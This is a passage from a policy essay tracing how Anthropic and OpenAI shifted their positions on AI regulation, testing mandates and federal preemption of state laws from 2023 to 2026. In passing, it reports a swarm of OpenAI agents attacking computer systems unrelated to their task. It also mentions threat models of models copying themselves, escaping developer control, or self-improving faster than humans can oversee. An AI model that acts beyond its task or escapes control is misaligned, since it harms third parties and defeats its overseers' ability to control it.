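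Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who led its policy work, criticised the bill on X that month. He said Anthropic had not taken a position, but he thought some of the definitions were too broad or unclear. He wrote that the state might impose multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations, and called this "a real risk to smaller companies".

Bores replied that the bill covered only developers spending more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. He accused Clark of repeating a falsehood that lobbyists were using to portray the bill as a burden on start-ups. He added that courts usually reserve maximum fines for severe violations. Gounardes said he had designed the bill to exclude small companies.

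Bores was right about who the bill covered, since a company that can spend $100 million on training is not small in any ordinary sense. Anthropic had accepted this reasoning a year earlier, when it told Newsom that SB 1047, which had a similar threshold, largely spared smaller companies. Clark may have had a point about unclear definitions.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The final version used the same $500 million revenue threshold, dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, and reduced the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Anthropic welcomed the law. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that the company had helped pass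 it. That can only be true of the later stages, because the legislature had approved the stronger bill without Anthropic's support and despite Clark's criticism.

### The European code of practice

The European Union had already made some safety duties binding through its AI Act. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that developers of general-purpose models could sign to show they complied with the act. The code's safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, requires signatories to write a safety framework, give it to regulators and report serious incidents. They must also use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched and found no suitable evaluator.

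Anthropic announced on 21 July 2025 that it intended to sign the EU code of practice, and it did. Critics allege that its representatives had first lobbied European officials privately to weaken the code's duties. The allegation rests on accounts of private conversations and remains unproven, but the signature does not refute it, because a company can lobby to weaken a code and then sign it.

The signature is more important as evidence of Anthropic's American position. Seven weeks before the company endorsed SB 53, which did not require audits, it agreed to outside evaluation in Europe. It evidently did not consider outside evaluation unworkable in 2025, at least with an exemption for when good evaluators were hard to find.

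### The June 2026 proposals

In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that "it is time to go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation". His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose abilities had shown that frontier models were a real danger to cybersecurity. He expected that biological risks might soon follow, and that serious risks from AI acting on its own might come not long after.

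He compared frontier models to aircraft and made the Federal Aviation Administration his model for a regulator. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a computing threshold in four areas:

- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of human control
- automated research that could speed up the other three

The government would be able to "block or deter" the deployment of a model that presented unacceptable risks, and to reverse a release. This power would be limited to these four areas and include safeguards against political favouritism. Amodei left open whether a public agency or authorised private organisations should do the testing.

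Amodei also explained in the essay why Anthropic had asked for less in between. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, the company could see that AI might become dangerous but didn't know exactly how, so detailed laws would probably have created pointless work and missed the main risks. He pointed to Anthropic's own safety policy, the RSP, where unimportant requirements could easily take up 95 percent of the effort. Disclosure would provide the evidence for better laws later.

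Anthropic's experience with the RSP is relevant, and the company had used the same argument against parts of SB 1047. But Amodei's history leaves out his July 2023 testimony, in which he asked for mandatory testing although people understood the risks less well than in 2025. Uncertainty about the risks can't by itself explain why he later asked for less. In his December 2026 post, he also described Anthropic as the first large AI company to support moving from transparency to testing with a real power to block releases. That may be true of detailed legislative proposals, but he had asked for much the same thing in 2023, and Altman had suggested licensing two months before that.

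In a detailed framework published alongside the essay, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. To be covered, a developer would also have to earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a rich laboratory with few customers, which has only the lighter duties under SB 53.

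Developers would test their own models and publish a risk report at least every six months. Within six months of the law's passage, they would also have to engage at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted report, examine the most capable models, question the company and publish its own view of the risks. Anthropic warned that companies might seek out a lenient evaluator, and suggested that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

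Anthropic was more cautious about blocking releases than Amodei's comparison with aircraft implied. It offered policymakers "a range of options" and said they could begin with a lighter approach. Under the main option, an agency would look for specific violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding that a model already in use posed a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could then impose fines, stop the developer from releasing further models or, in extreme cases, restrict the existing one. Possible safeguards included requiring the agency to go to court and forbidding it to act on its own assessment of the risk.

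Under Anthropic's main option, a developer could release a model unless the government found grounds to stop it, whereas an aircraft maker may not sell a new design until the regulator has certified it. The difference matters most in an urgent or disputed case, because a delayed decision would keep the aircraft off the market but allow the model's release.

### The leaked bill

Anthropic then turned the framework into a draft federal bill and showed it to a few congressional offices. *Politico* published the draft on 16 October 2026. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July. Both bills required third-party evaluators, but Anthropic's let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that these evaluators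 would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

To block a model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would not have deferred to the department or to the independent evaluators. The court would have had to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, who had explained SB 1047's amendments for one of that bill's sponsors and was now at the campaign group Encode, objected that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model on the market. He said the draft made him "viscerally angry". The draft would also have overridden the main state laws on frontier AI.

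Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered that the draft translated the June framework into legal language and did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger earlier cited as thezvi, replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company circulating a bill shows which compromise it would accept, and that this one was unacceptable. Mowshowitz's argument is stronger, though Cimino's description was partly accurate. Going through a court was one of the framework's options, but the drafters chose the options that restrained the government most and omitted the framework's ideas for licensing and rating evaluators.

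Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic had promised to revise the text. In December Amodei took responsibility for two mistakes: presenting the text as if it were a complete bill and making its override of state laws too broad. He said he had not read the draft because it was only a quick attempt to put the framework into legal form, not a serious push to pass a bill.

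He still defended the use of courts, arguing that agencies with unlimited discretion over releases often follow no disciplined process and approve too much, while agencies that must justify their decisions, for instance to a court, tend to be stricter. He acknowledged that this argument could look self-interested. It is reasonable, but he gave no example, and it is a better case for requiring a regulator to give reasons than for having a court ignore the regulator's expertise. The aviation agency he had chosen as a model can withhold a certificate without first going to court.

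### Pacing the frontier

By then Amodei had gone beyond the June proposals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that companies had to slow the pace at which they made models more capable. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he feared it could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and called on governments to require other frontier developers to do the same.

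Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, set out five elements for legislation. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes most of their wording:

1. **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess each new frontier model when they began training it and when they began using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
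2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would carry out compulsory tests.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to give outside evaluators the access Anthropic had promised.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A much more capable model could not help to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the wait.
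5. **Pacing.** The government would block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching progress in safety and security.

The requirement for licensed testers corrected one of the leaked bill's main weaknesses. Amodei also wanted the government to be able to block training and internal use as well as public releases, but through a "well-defined administrative process". His 2023 testimony had proposed nothing like a waiting period.

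Anthropic adopted part of the plan voluntarily. It would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to improve later ones, and it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) noted that 14 days was far shorter than the wait Amodei recommended for everyone, and linked the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that OpenAI's leaders published their own call for limits on the same day.

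Safety researchers mostly welcomed the direction but thought the measures too weak. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supported the first three elements and the power to block models. He estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout. He estimated that postponing the training run would delay it by only two or three days. He wanted an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown with China.

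Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, reached a similar conclusion about superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay ASI by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because researchers could keep using the previous model, which would be only slightly worse. In September Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but on these figures his own proposal would not delay ASI that long. This estimate and the earlier one both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent forecasts would be.

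The mathematician Olle Häggström was harsher, having first compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) revised the slower speed to 85. The criticism is fair of the 14-day wait, which Amodei himself called a small first step, but less fair of the proposed law, which would let an agency make the wait much longer.

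Amodei wrote that new rules should not weaken existing liability, and that a company should remain responsible for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care, even if it had complied with every AI law. This part of his essay attracted less attention, but Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agreed with it in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

### What Anthropic gave up and what it restored

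Between July 2023 and September 2025, Anthropic stopped asking American lawmakers to require outside testing of AI models, block the release of models that didn't pass, and create a way to recall models that later proved dangerous. It also dropped the liability scheme it had proposed in 2024. It kept asking for incident reports and for disclosure of how companies test their models, both of which it had supported in 2023, and it accepted broader whistleblower protection than it had wanted in 2024.

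In 2026 Anthropic fully restored outside testing to its policy proposals and added evaluators stationed inside companies. It also restored the power to recall a model, though the June framework reserved this for extreme cases. Amodei defended ordinary negligence law but did not revive the 2024 liability scheme.

Anthropic only partly returned to the rule that a model must pass tests before release. Amodei's 2023 proposal put the burden on the developer. In June 2026, Anthropic's position was mostly that the government had to find a reason to intervene, and the leaked bill made that even harder. The November essay proposed a broader government power to block models but did not clearly say that a developer must wait for approval. When Amodei published his December 2026 post, Congress had still not enacted the binding tests he had wanted in place by 2025 or 2026.

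## Where has Anthropic stood on federal law overriding state AI laws?

Congress can override state laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so a company's position on federal preemption matters at least as much as its position on any one state bill. Anthropic has publicly opposed blocking state laws with nothing to replace them, but until late 2026 it was willing to let Congress override state safety laws in return for a national one. It asked for disclosure rules in 2025 and raised that demand to compulsory testing in 2026. In December 2026 Amodei said that federal law should mainly be a minimum that states could exceed.

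### Three kinds of preemption

Politicians and companies often describe themselves as for or against preemption, but the word covers three quite different policies:

1. **Bare override.** Congress stops the states from regulating AI and passes no rules of its own.
2. **Override in exchange for a federal law.** Congress passes national rules and stops the states from adding to them on the same subject. The national law is a ceiling.
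3. **Federal floor.** Congress passes national rules, and any state may add stricter ones.

Suppose one state requires outside audits of frontier models, and Congress then passes a law requiring only published safety plans. Every developer would have to publish a plan. The state could still require audits if the federal law were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling. A bare override, which blocks state laws without setting a federal standard, would leave neither requirement in place. The value of exchanging state laws for a federal one therefore depends on how strong the federal law is, and a weak enough law is little better than a bare override.

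The usual argument for a ceiling is that companies can't sensibly follow fifty sets of rules. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal AI law has to be "unifying" and preemptive, because experience with other digital technologies shows that a patchwork of state laws is costly and confusing. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, argues for a floor, warning that taking power away from the states could entrench the industry's power.

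At the end of 2025, the patchwork of state laws on frontier safety was still small. New York had amended the RAISE Act to resemble California's SB 53, and a developer could meet most of the requirements of both laws with one safety plan. The patchwork argument for federal preemption is stronger for AI law in general, since dozens of states had passed rules on other uses of AI. It would also be stronger for frontier safety if many more states wrote their own laws.

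### What Anthropic reportedly said in 2024

Anthropic's leaders reportedly argued to their own staff in 2024 that state AI laws would create a patchwork of rules. That argument alone doesn't show which policy they wanted, because someone who opposes fifty sets of state rules may want one strict national law or no rules at all. Publicly, in its August 2024 letter to Newsom, Anthropic preferred federal law but was willing to let a state act first.

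Mikhail Samin, the campaigner who accused Anthropic of weakening SB 1047, alleges that in December 2024 Anthropic's Jack Clark tried to persuade Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, to support federal preemption of state AI laws. Samin relies on unnamed sources.

A published reply objected that nobody can assess such a strong claim without more context, since Obernolte may already have been planning to push for preemption and Clark may only have been discussing those plans with him. The reply expressed doubt that Clark came up with the idea, and added that almost everything depends on which state laws Congress would override and what it would enact instead.

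This objection is right, because the allegation fits two different positions and so can't establish what Anthropic wanted in 2024. If Clark asked for an override with no national safety law attached, Anthropic was privately seeking something that Amodei publicly attacked six months later. If he discussed preemption as part of such a law, his private position was roughly the one Amodei later published.

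### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by a simple majority but only covers measures that affect the federal budget. Quartz reported that the AI provision might have to be removed because of this rule. Some Republicans, including Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, and a bipartisan group of state attorneys general had also opposed the provision.

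Amodei opposed the moratorium in a *New York Times* essay on 5 June. *In 10 years, all bets are off* quotes him as "sympathetic" to the worry that inconsistent state laws could burden companies or weaken the US against China. But he called a ten-year ban "far too blunt an instrument" for a technology that could fundamentally change the world within two years. Without a federal plan, he wrote, the country would have "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop".

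He proposed that Congress and the White House instead create a national transparency standard requiring developers of frontier models to publish their policies for testing models and reducing serious risks. He suggested that in the meantime states could pass narrow disclosure laws that a federal standard would later override (CryptoSlate, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*).

The essay rejected overriding state laws with nothing in their place, but Amodei would accept an override in exchange for a federal transparency law. The law he wanted was modest, at the second of the five levels of obligation, the same level as SB 53. That month New York's legislature passed the original RAISE Act, which banned unreasonably risky releases. A federal transparency law that overrode state safety laws would have cancelled that ban without replacing it with anything comparable.

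On 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium from the bill by 99 votes to 1. The margin overstates opposition to preemption, because at least three senators who voted against the moratorium were open to overriding state laws if a federal standard replaced them. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who proposed the amendment that removed the moratorium, released a draft federal law in March 2026 that would override conflicting state laws. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also lists Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell as supporters of a uniform federal standard.

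Amodei returned to the subject in October 2025, after weeks of public criticism from allies of the administration. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025), he stressed how much he and the White House agreed on. He described the moratorium as a "single proposed amendment" with which Anthropic had respectfully disagreed, because it would have blocked state action "without offering a federal alternative". He wrote that Anthropic's longstanding position was that "a uniform federal approach is preferable to a patchwork of state laws".

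He also answered the claim that state regulation would give China the lead in AI, arguing that the real danger was selling American chips to China, not a single state law that applied only to the largest companies. This is a good reply to the China argument as people used it against SB 53. It also weakens the case for uniformity, because if one state's law does so little damage, Congress has less reason to override it.

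Federal law can make AI rules uniform only if it limits what states can require, because a federal minimum would let each state add different rules. So in October 2025 Anthropic still favoured overriding state laws in exchange for federal requirements, and disclosure was still the only safety duty it was asking Congress to impose.

### Later attempts, and the executive order

Supporters of preemption next tried to attach a moratorium to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. LawAI thought this was unlikely to succeed and said an ordinary bill would also struggle. Outside reconciliation, a bill needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so Republicans would have to win over seven Democrats. Democrats have little reason to vote for preemption unless they get something in return. The defence bill passed without a moratorium.

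In December 2025 Trump acted without Congress and signed an executive order against state AI laws. A president cannot cancel state laws by decree, so he directed the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge them in court. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered too burdensome.

The task force's first case began when xAI, Musk's company, sued on 9 April 2026 to stop Colorado from enforcing its AI Act, according to *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026). The Justice Department joined the case against the state two weeks later, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. Within three days, a court blocked enforcement, and Colorado's legislators moved to replace the act with a narrower one. Jung counts this as the task force's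 first win. It is weak evidence that the government's legal arguments were sound, since the state had already agreed to pause, but it showed that a federal lawsuit could make a state back down while Congress did nothing.

Musk had supported SB 1047 in 2024, and his company was now challenging Colorado's AI act in court. The two positions are compatible, because SB 1047 dealt with catastrophes, while Colorado's act dealt mainly with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending.

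In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* (2026) reported that the administration wanted a law by the end of the year. The framework also covered child safety, privacy, copyright and liability, which gave Congress many issues to bargain over. By June, The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* described negotiations over a deal that would give Republicans the override in return for online safety legislation. That deal would have overridden state laws on frontier safety without replacing them with a federal one.

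In a December 2026 post, which 凤凰网 translated, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had spent most of 2025 and 2026 on the defensive, putting substantial resources into fighting each of several attempts to preempt state AI laws. Much of this work was private, so outsiders can't check most of it, though they can check the election spending.

### Election spending

Leading the Future, a network of political action committees, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its early backers included Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that had led the opposition to SB 1047, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It campaigned for a single national framework in place of state laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, who was running for Congress.

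Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group led by two former members of Congress, one from each party. The company said the group would oppose preempting state laws unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards. In his December post, Amodei said more bluntly that the purpose was to fund forces to counter Leading the Future.

The donation is better evidence than an essay, because it cost money and set Anthropic against a powerful part of its own industry. But the donation was relatively small. Leading the Future had started with at least five times as much, and $20 million was about one day's sales at the revenue Amodei reported in October 2025, $7 billion a year. The condition attached to the donation was also still a version of the exchange, because Anthropic was paying to stop Congress from overriding state laws without a good enough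 federal law in return, and had not ruled out an override that came with one.

### The June 2026 condition

On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a draft federal law. Grande (2026), in *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, reported that large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and that states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. LawAI called the proposal the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but said Congress should not pass it as written. It said a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an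 excellent first step".

Anthropic published its own terms six days later. *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the company asked Congress not to block state rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. Anthropic specified that the federal law had to be "at least as strong as the framework we are proposing today", which meant mandatory outside evaluation and some power to block or deter a release. A year earlier, Amodei had been willing to accept a disclosure law.

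The framework also limited how much state law Congress could override. Courts sometimes decide that Congress meant to take over a whole field of regulation, even where a federal law does not mention a particular state rule. To prevent this, Anthropic wanted preemption to apply only to functions that Congress expressly took over, such as catastrophic-risk testing, the licensing of evaluators and closely related reporting. Judges would resolve any ambiguity in favour of the states. People could still sue under state law, and a developer's compliance with the federal rules would not by itself be a defence.

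These serious limits would have left states free to regulate child safety, consumer protection and much else. On catastrophic risk, however, the framework would still have let federal law limit how strict state rules could be. If Congress passed a testing law and a state later decided that the tests were too weak, the state could not necessarily add its own. That is a real drawback for a company that expects the dangers to grow quickly, because Congress is slow to update its laws. Amodei complained about this slowness at length in his essay, published with the framework.

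### What the leaked draft would have overridden

Stanciuc reported that the draft bill that leaked in October 2026 would have overridden state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, but left in place those on child safety and civil rights. Hashim named three laws it would have overridden: SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, an Illinois law passed earlier in 2026. Anthropic had supported all three.

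Much of this resembled the FRONTIER Act, the bill that Obernolte and Trahan had developed from their June draft. Anthropic's version would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The only remaining way to suspend one for that reason would have been for the Commerce Department to go through a federal court. Nathan Calvin of Encode concluded that the bill would probably make it harder to get a court order restricting a frontier model than it is under existing law.

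The danger also had to be foreseeable and imminent, and to involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Anthropic took the damage and casualty figures from California's SB 53, where they determine which risks a company must plan for and disclose. In the draft, they would instead have limited when the federal government could act.

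Hashim's other main objection was that the law could not adapt. The Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or defined what counted as a safe model. With the states shut out as well, only a new act of Congress could have strengthened the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, said that anyone overriding many state safety laws should at least create a federal system that can evolve.

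The draft would have overridden state laws on third-party evaluation without setting any federal standard for evaluators. States might then have had no way to stop developers from hiring lenient auditors. The draft was weaker on this point than the June framework, so by the company's own test it did not justify its preemption of state laws.

Anthropic's Anthony Cimino responded within three days. In the statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Cimino said that since 2024 Anthropic had wanted Congress to override state AI safety law only in return for a "very strong federal standard", and that any preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like". He pointed out that the draft left whistleblower laws and ordinary liability law in place, and promised to make clearer that states could set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model.

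Cimino's history is too generous. The standard Amodei proposed in June 2025 covered only disclosure, and by June 2026 he wanted to go further. More accurately, Anthropic had always wanted a federal law in exchange for overriding state laws, but its idea of a strong one had changed.

He also compared the draft to the Atomic Energy Act and the federal rules for high-risk medical devices, both of which override state law. The comparison works against him because both give a federal regulator the power to refuse permission in advance, and the draft created no such regulator. A nuclear plant needs a federal licence before it can operate, and a high-risk medical device normally needs federal approval before it goes on sale.

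His strongest argument was that some members of Congress are very reluctant to pass any AI law that does not restrict regulation, so a bill without preemption may have no chance. LawAI's count of Senate votes supports him, since a bill would need support from both parties to pass and preemption is what many Republicans want from the deal. This explains why Anthropic would include some preemption, but not why it would offer so much in an opening draft, before anyone had agreed to a strong federal law in return.

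Hashim thought Anthropic wrote the bill to protect itself after the Trump administration had targeted it. Earlier in 2026, the government had blacklisted the company as a supply-chain risk because it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Fear of arbitrary federal power could well explain why the draft made the Commerce Department go to court, but it doesn't explain the ban on state suspensions well, because no state had blacklisted Anthropic.

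### Amodei's December statement

In his own account on 7 December, Amodei wrote that some congressional offices had asked for the framework in legislative language, and that he told his team to go ahead because he wanted to show that Anthropic was serious about it. He also thought a federal AI law might, for the first time, be something better than pure preemption. But he said the text on preemption was too broad and that he had not read it. If this had been a serious attempt to pass a bill, he wrote, he would have read every word twice, as he had with SB 1047, and spent weeks in Washington discussing it with legislators.

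Some evidence suggests that the breadth was a mistake. The framework published in June was much narrower, and Cimino promised a revision almost at once, seven weeks before Amodei's post. But the drafters had clearly thought about preemption, since they listed exceptions and resolved ambiguities in the states' favour. They also did not copy the ban on state suspensions from the FRONTIER Act, which contained no such ban. Amodei's statement is credible about what he knew, but it does not explain why his staff wrote the clause and showed it to Congress. Anthropic had written in June that preemption was powerful and should be "surgical", so this was the part of the text that most needed his attention.

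In the post, Amodei also made a new commitment that Anthropic would support the five elements of his November essay, with federal preemption serving mainly as a floor and not as a ceiling. A floor gives up uniformity because it lets a state require stricter tests than Congress does. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reported him as saying that the company's regulatory position had not changed, but its position on preemption had. In October 2025 he preferred a uniform national approach, and in June 2026 the company would still have let a strong federal law displace state rules on catastrophic-risk testing.

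"Mainly" allows exceptions, which Amodei did not list. They could be as small as a common form for reporting incidents or as large as the testing rules themselves. A federal floor will also be harder to pass, because it offers little to the members of Congress who most want preemption. If they refuse to vote for one, Anthropic will have to choose between a federal testing law that overrides state laws and no federal law at all.

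## How did OpenAI go from proposing licences to opposing them?

OpenAI reduced its demands for regulation further than Anthropic did. In 2023 Sam Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license the most powerful AI models. By March 2025 OpenAI wanted a purely voluntary federal scheme, and in May Altman told senators that a heavy-handed approval process would be "disastrous". OpenAI asked for compulsory national rules again in September 2026, three months after Anthropic did.

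### Two Senate hearings

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a scientist who often criticises the AI industry. Senator Lindsey Graham asked him whether "these tools you're creating should be licensed". Altman answered, "Yes. We've been calling for this." He also agreed that an agency should be able to take a licence away. Montgomery opposed a new agency, so Altman was asking for more regulation than IBM wanted.

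Senator John Kennedy then asked the witnesses which two or three reforms they would choose. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Altman gives three:

1. **Licences.** A new agency would license any project above a certain level of capability and make sure it met safety standards.
2. **Required tests.** The standards would include "specific tests that a model has to pass before it can be deployed". One might check whether a model could copy itself and escape.
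3. **Independent audits.** Outside experts would judge whether the model met the standards.

Altman limited his licensing proposal in two ways. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for models closer to AGI. He also told Senator Jon Ossoff that the rules should not hold back small companies, researchers or open-source projects. He said computing power was the easiest way to decide which models needed a licence, but he preferred to judge them by what they could do. His examples were models that could manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents.

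In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) wrote more tentatively that the government "should consider" licensing or registration. Registration alone might not let an agency refuse anything.

Altman testified again on 8 May 2025, at a Commerce Committee hearing on winning the AI race. California's legislature had passed SB 1047 and only Newsom's veto had stopped it, but the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, said the bill had been overwhelmingly defeated. Cruz then asked how harmful it would be to follow the European Union and create "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous."

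Senator Brian Schatz asked Altman whether he meant that self-regulation was "sufficient at the current moment". "No, I think some policy is good," Altman said, but he added that he had grown more afraid of policy going too far "as I've learned more about how the world works".

| Subject | Altman in May 2023 | Altman in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Government approval | Wanted an agency to license the most powerful models | Called a heavy-handed approval process "disastrous" |
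| Safety standards | Wanted tests that a model must pass before release | Wanted the industry to work out standards, which government could then adopt |
| Outside checks | Wanted compulsory independent audits | Praised outside testing when a senator asked about voluntary evaluations |
| Form of regulation | A new federal agency | One "light touch" federal framework instead of differing state laws |

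### Did Altman reverse himself?

Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, summarised the exchange with Cruz as Altman rejecting proposals that developers vet their systems before release. This summary is too broad, because Cruz asked about government approval, not about companies testing their own models. Cruz's wording also invited a strong answer, because it described a heavy-handed form of licensing that even a supporter of licensing could oppose. Altman's explanation was mostly about other issues: limits on training data, obstacles to building chips and data centres, and premature standards.

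A licence to release a model is a form of government approval before release. Altman did not tell Cruz that he still wanted one for the most dangerous models, and when Schatz gave him an opportunity, he named no specific rule. Later in the hearing he objected to the wait itself, saying the EU's "long process before a model can go out" kept safe products from Europeans for months. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether NIST, the federal standards agency, needed to set standards, the other three witnesses said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

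The limits Altman put on his 2023 licensing proposal do not explain the change either. He had wanted licences as the industry approached AGI, and in March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that American companies were approaching it. A month earlier, OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which was close to one of the thresholds he had suggested to Ossoff. By OpenAI's own account, his conditions for licensing were closer to being met, yet he had stopped asking for it. He had reversed his position, although his use of the word "disastrous" does not prove this by itself.

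Even while proposing licences in 2023, Altman was reluctant to accept rules for products OpenAI was already selling. Eight days after the 2023 hearing, he told reporters in London that the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. He withdrew the threat two days later.

### What OpenAI asked the White House for

In early 2025 the White House asked for suggestions for its new national AI strategy, the AI Action Plan, and received more than 8,700 responses, according to TechTarget. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, sent the company's proposals on 13 March.

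Lehane asked for relief from 781 AI bills that state legislators had proposed that year. Companies would instead work with the federal government "on a purely voluntary and optional basis". The Commerce Department would oversee the scheme, perhaps through a redesigned AI Safety Institute. Companies that took part would get help with security threats, protection for the information they shared and an easier route to government contracts. They would also get protection from liability and from state rules on the security of frontier models, such as SB 1047. Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that overriding state laws would take an act of Congress.

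This came close to overriding state rules without replacing them, because participating companies would escape binding state rules without accepting any binding federal ones. Lehane included a general principle that developers should follow "clear, common-sense technical standards" and be accountable if they don't, but he proposed no law to enforce it. The figure of 781 also exaggerates the burden, since it counts proposals on all kinds of AI issues, many of which would never become law. In August 2024 OpenAI had argued that the federal government should be responsible for frontier safety, but seven months later it was not asking the federal government to require any safety measures.

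Lehane based his argument mainly on competition with China. He wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and that state laws helped it because they were easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. He also warned that the race would be "effectively over" if only Chinese developers could train freely on copyrighted work.

He cited R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as evidence that the American lead was narrowing, and rated the model as at best equal to several American ones. Altman was calmer in May, when he told Cruz that DeepSeek was "not a huge deal."

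The enforcement argument is partly right, because California would find it hard to punish a company with no staff or assets in the United States. But Lehane did not estimate how much a law like SB 1047 would slow OpenAI down, so we can't tell whether it would have affected the race. The bill mainly required safety plans, precautions and audits, and OpenAI already tested its models and used outside experts.

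OpenAI's position on chips was more mixed. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule had divided countries into three tiers with different access to American AI chips. Lehane wanted to keep the tiers but move many more countries into the top one and remove the caps on how much computing power each could buy. China would stay in the bottom tier under strict controls, which the government could extend to more chips and the components used to make them. He also wanted allies to ban Chinese AI infrastructure, including Huawei's chips.

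He called this strategy "winning diffusion", meaning that most of the world would build on American technology. The strategy would also have given OpenAI more places to build and sell. In May, after the Trump administration decided to scrap the diffusion rule, Altman told Cruz he was "glad to see that rescinded", although two months earlier OpenAI had proposed keeping the rule's basic structure. He still wanted some restrictions, and said OpenAI intended to train its models and build its biggest data centres in the United States.

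### From SB 53 to a call for binding rules

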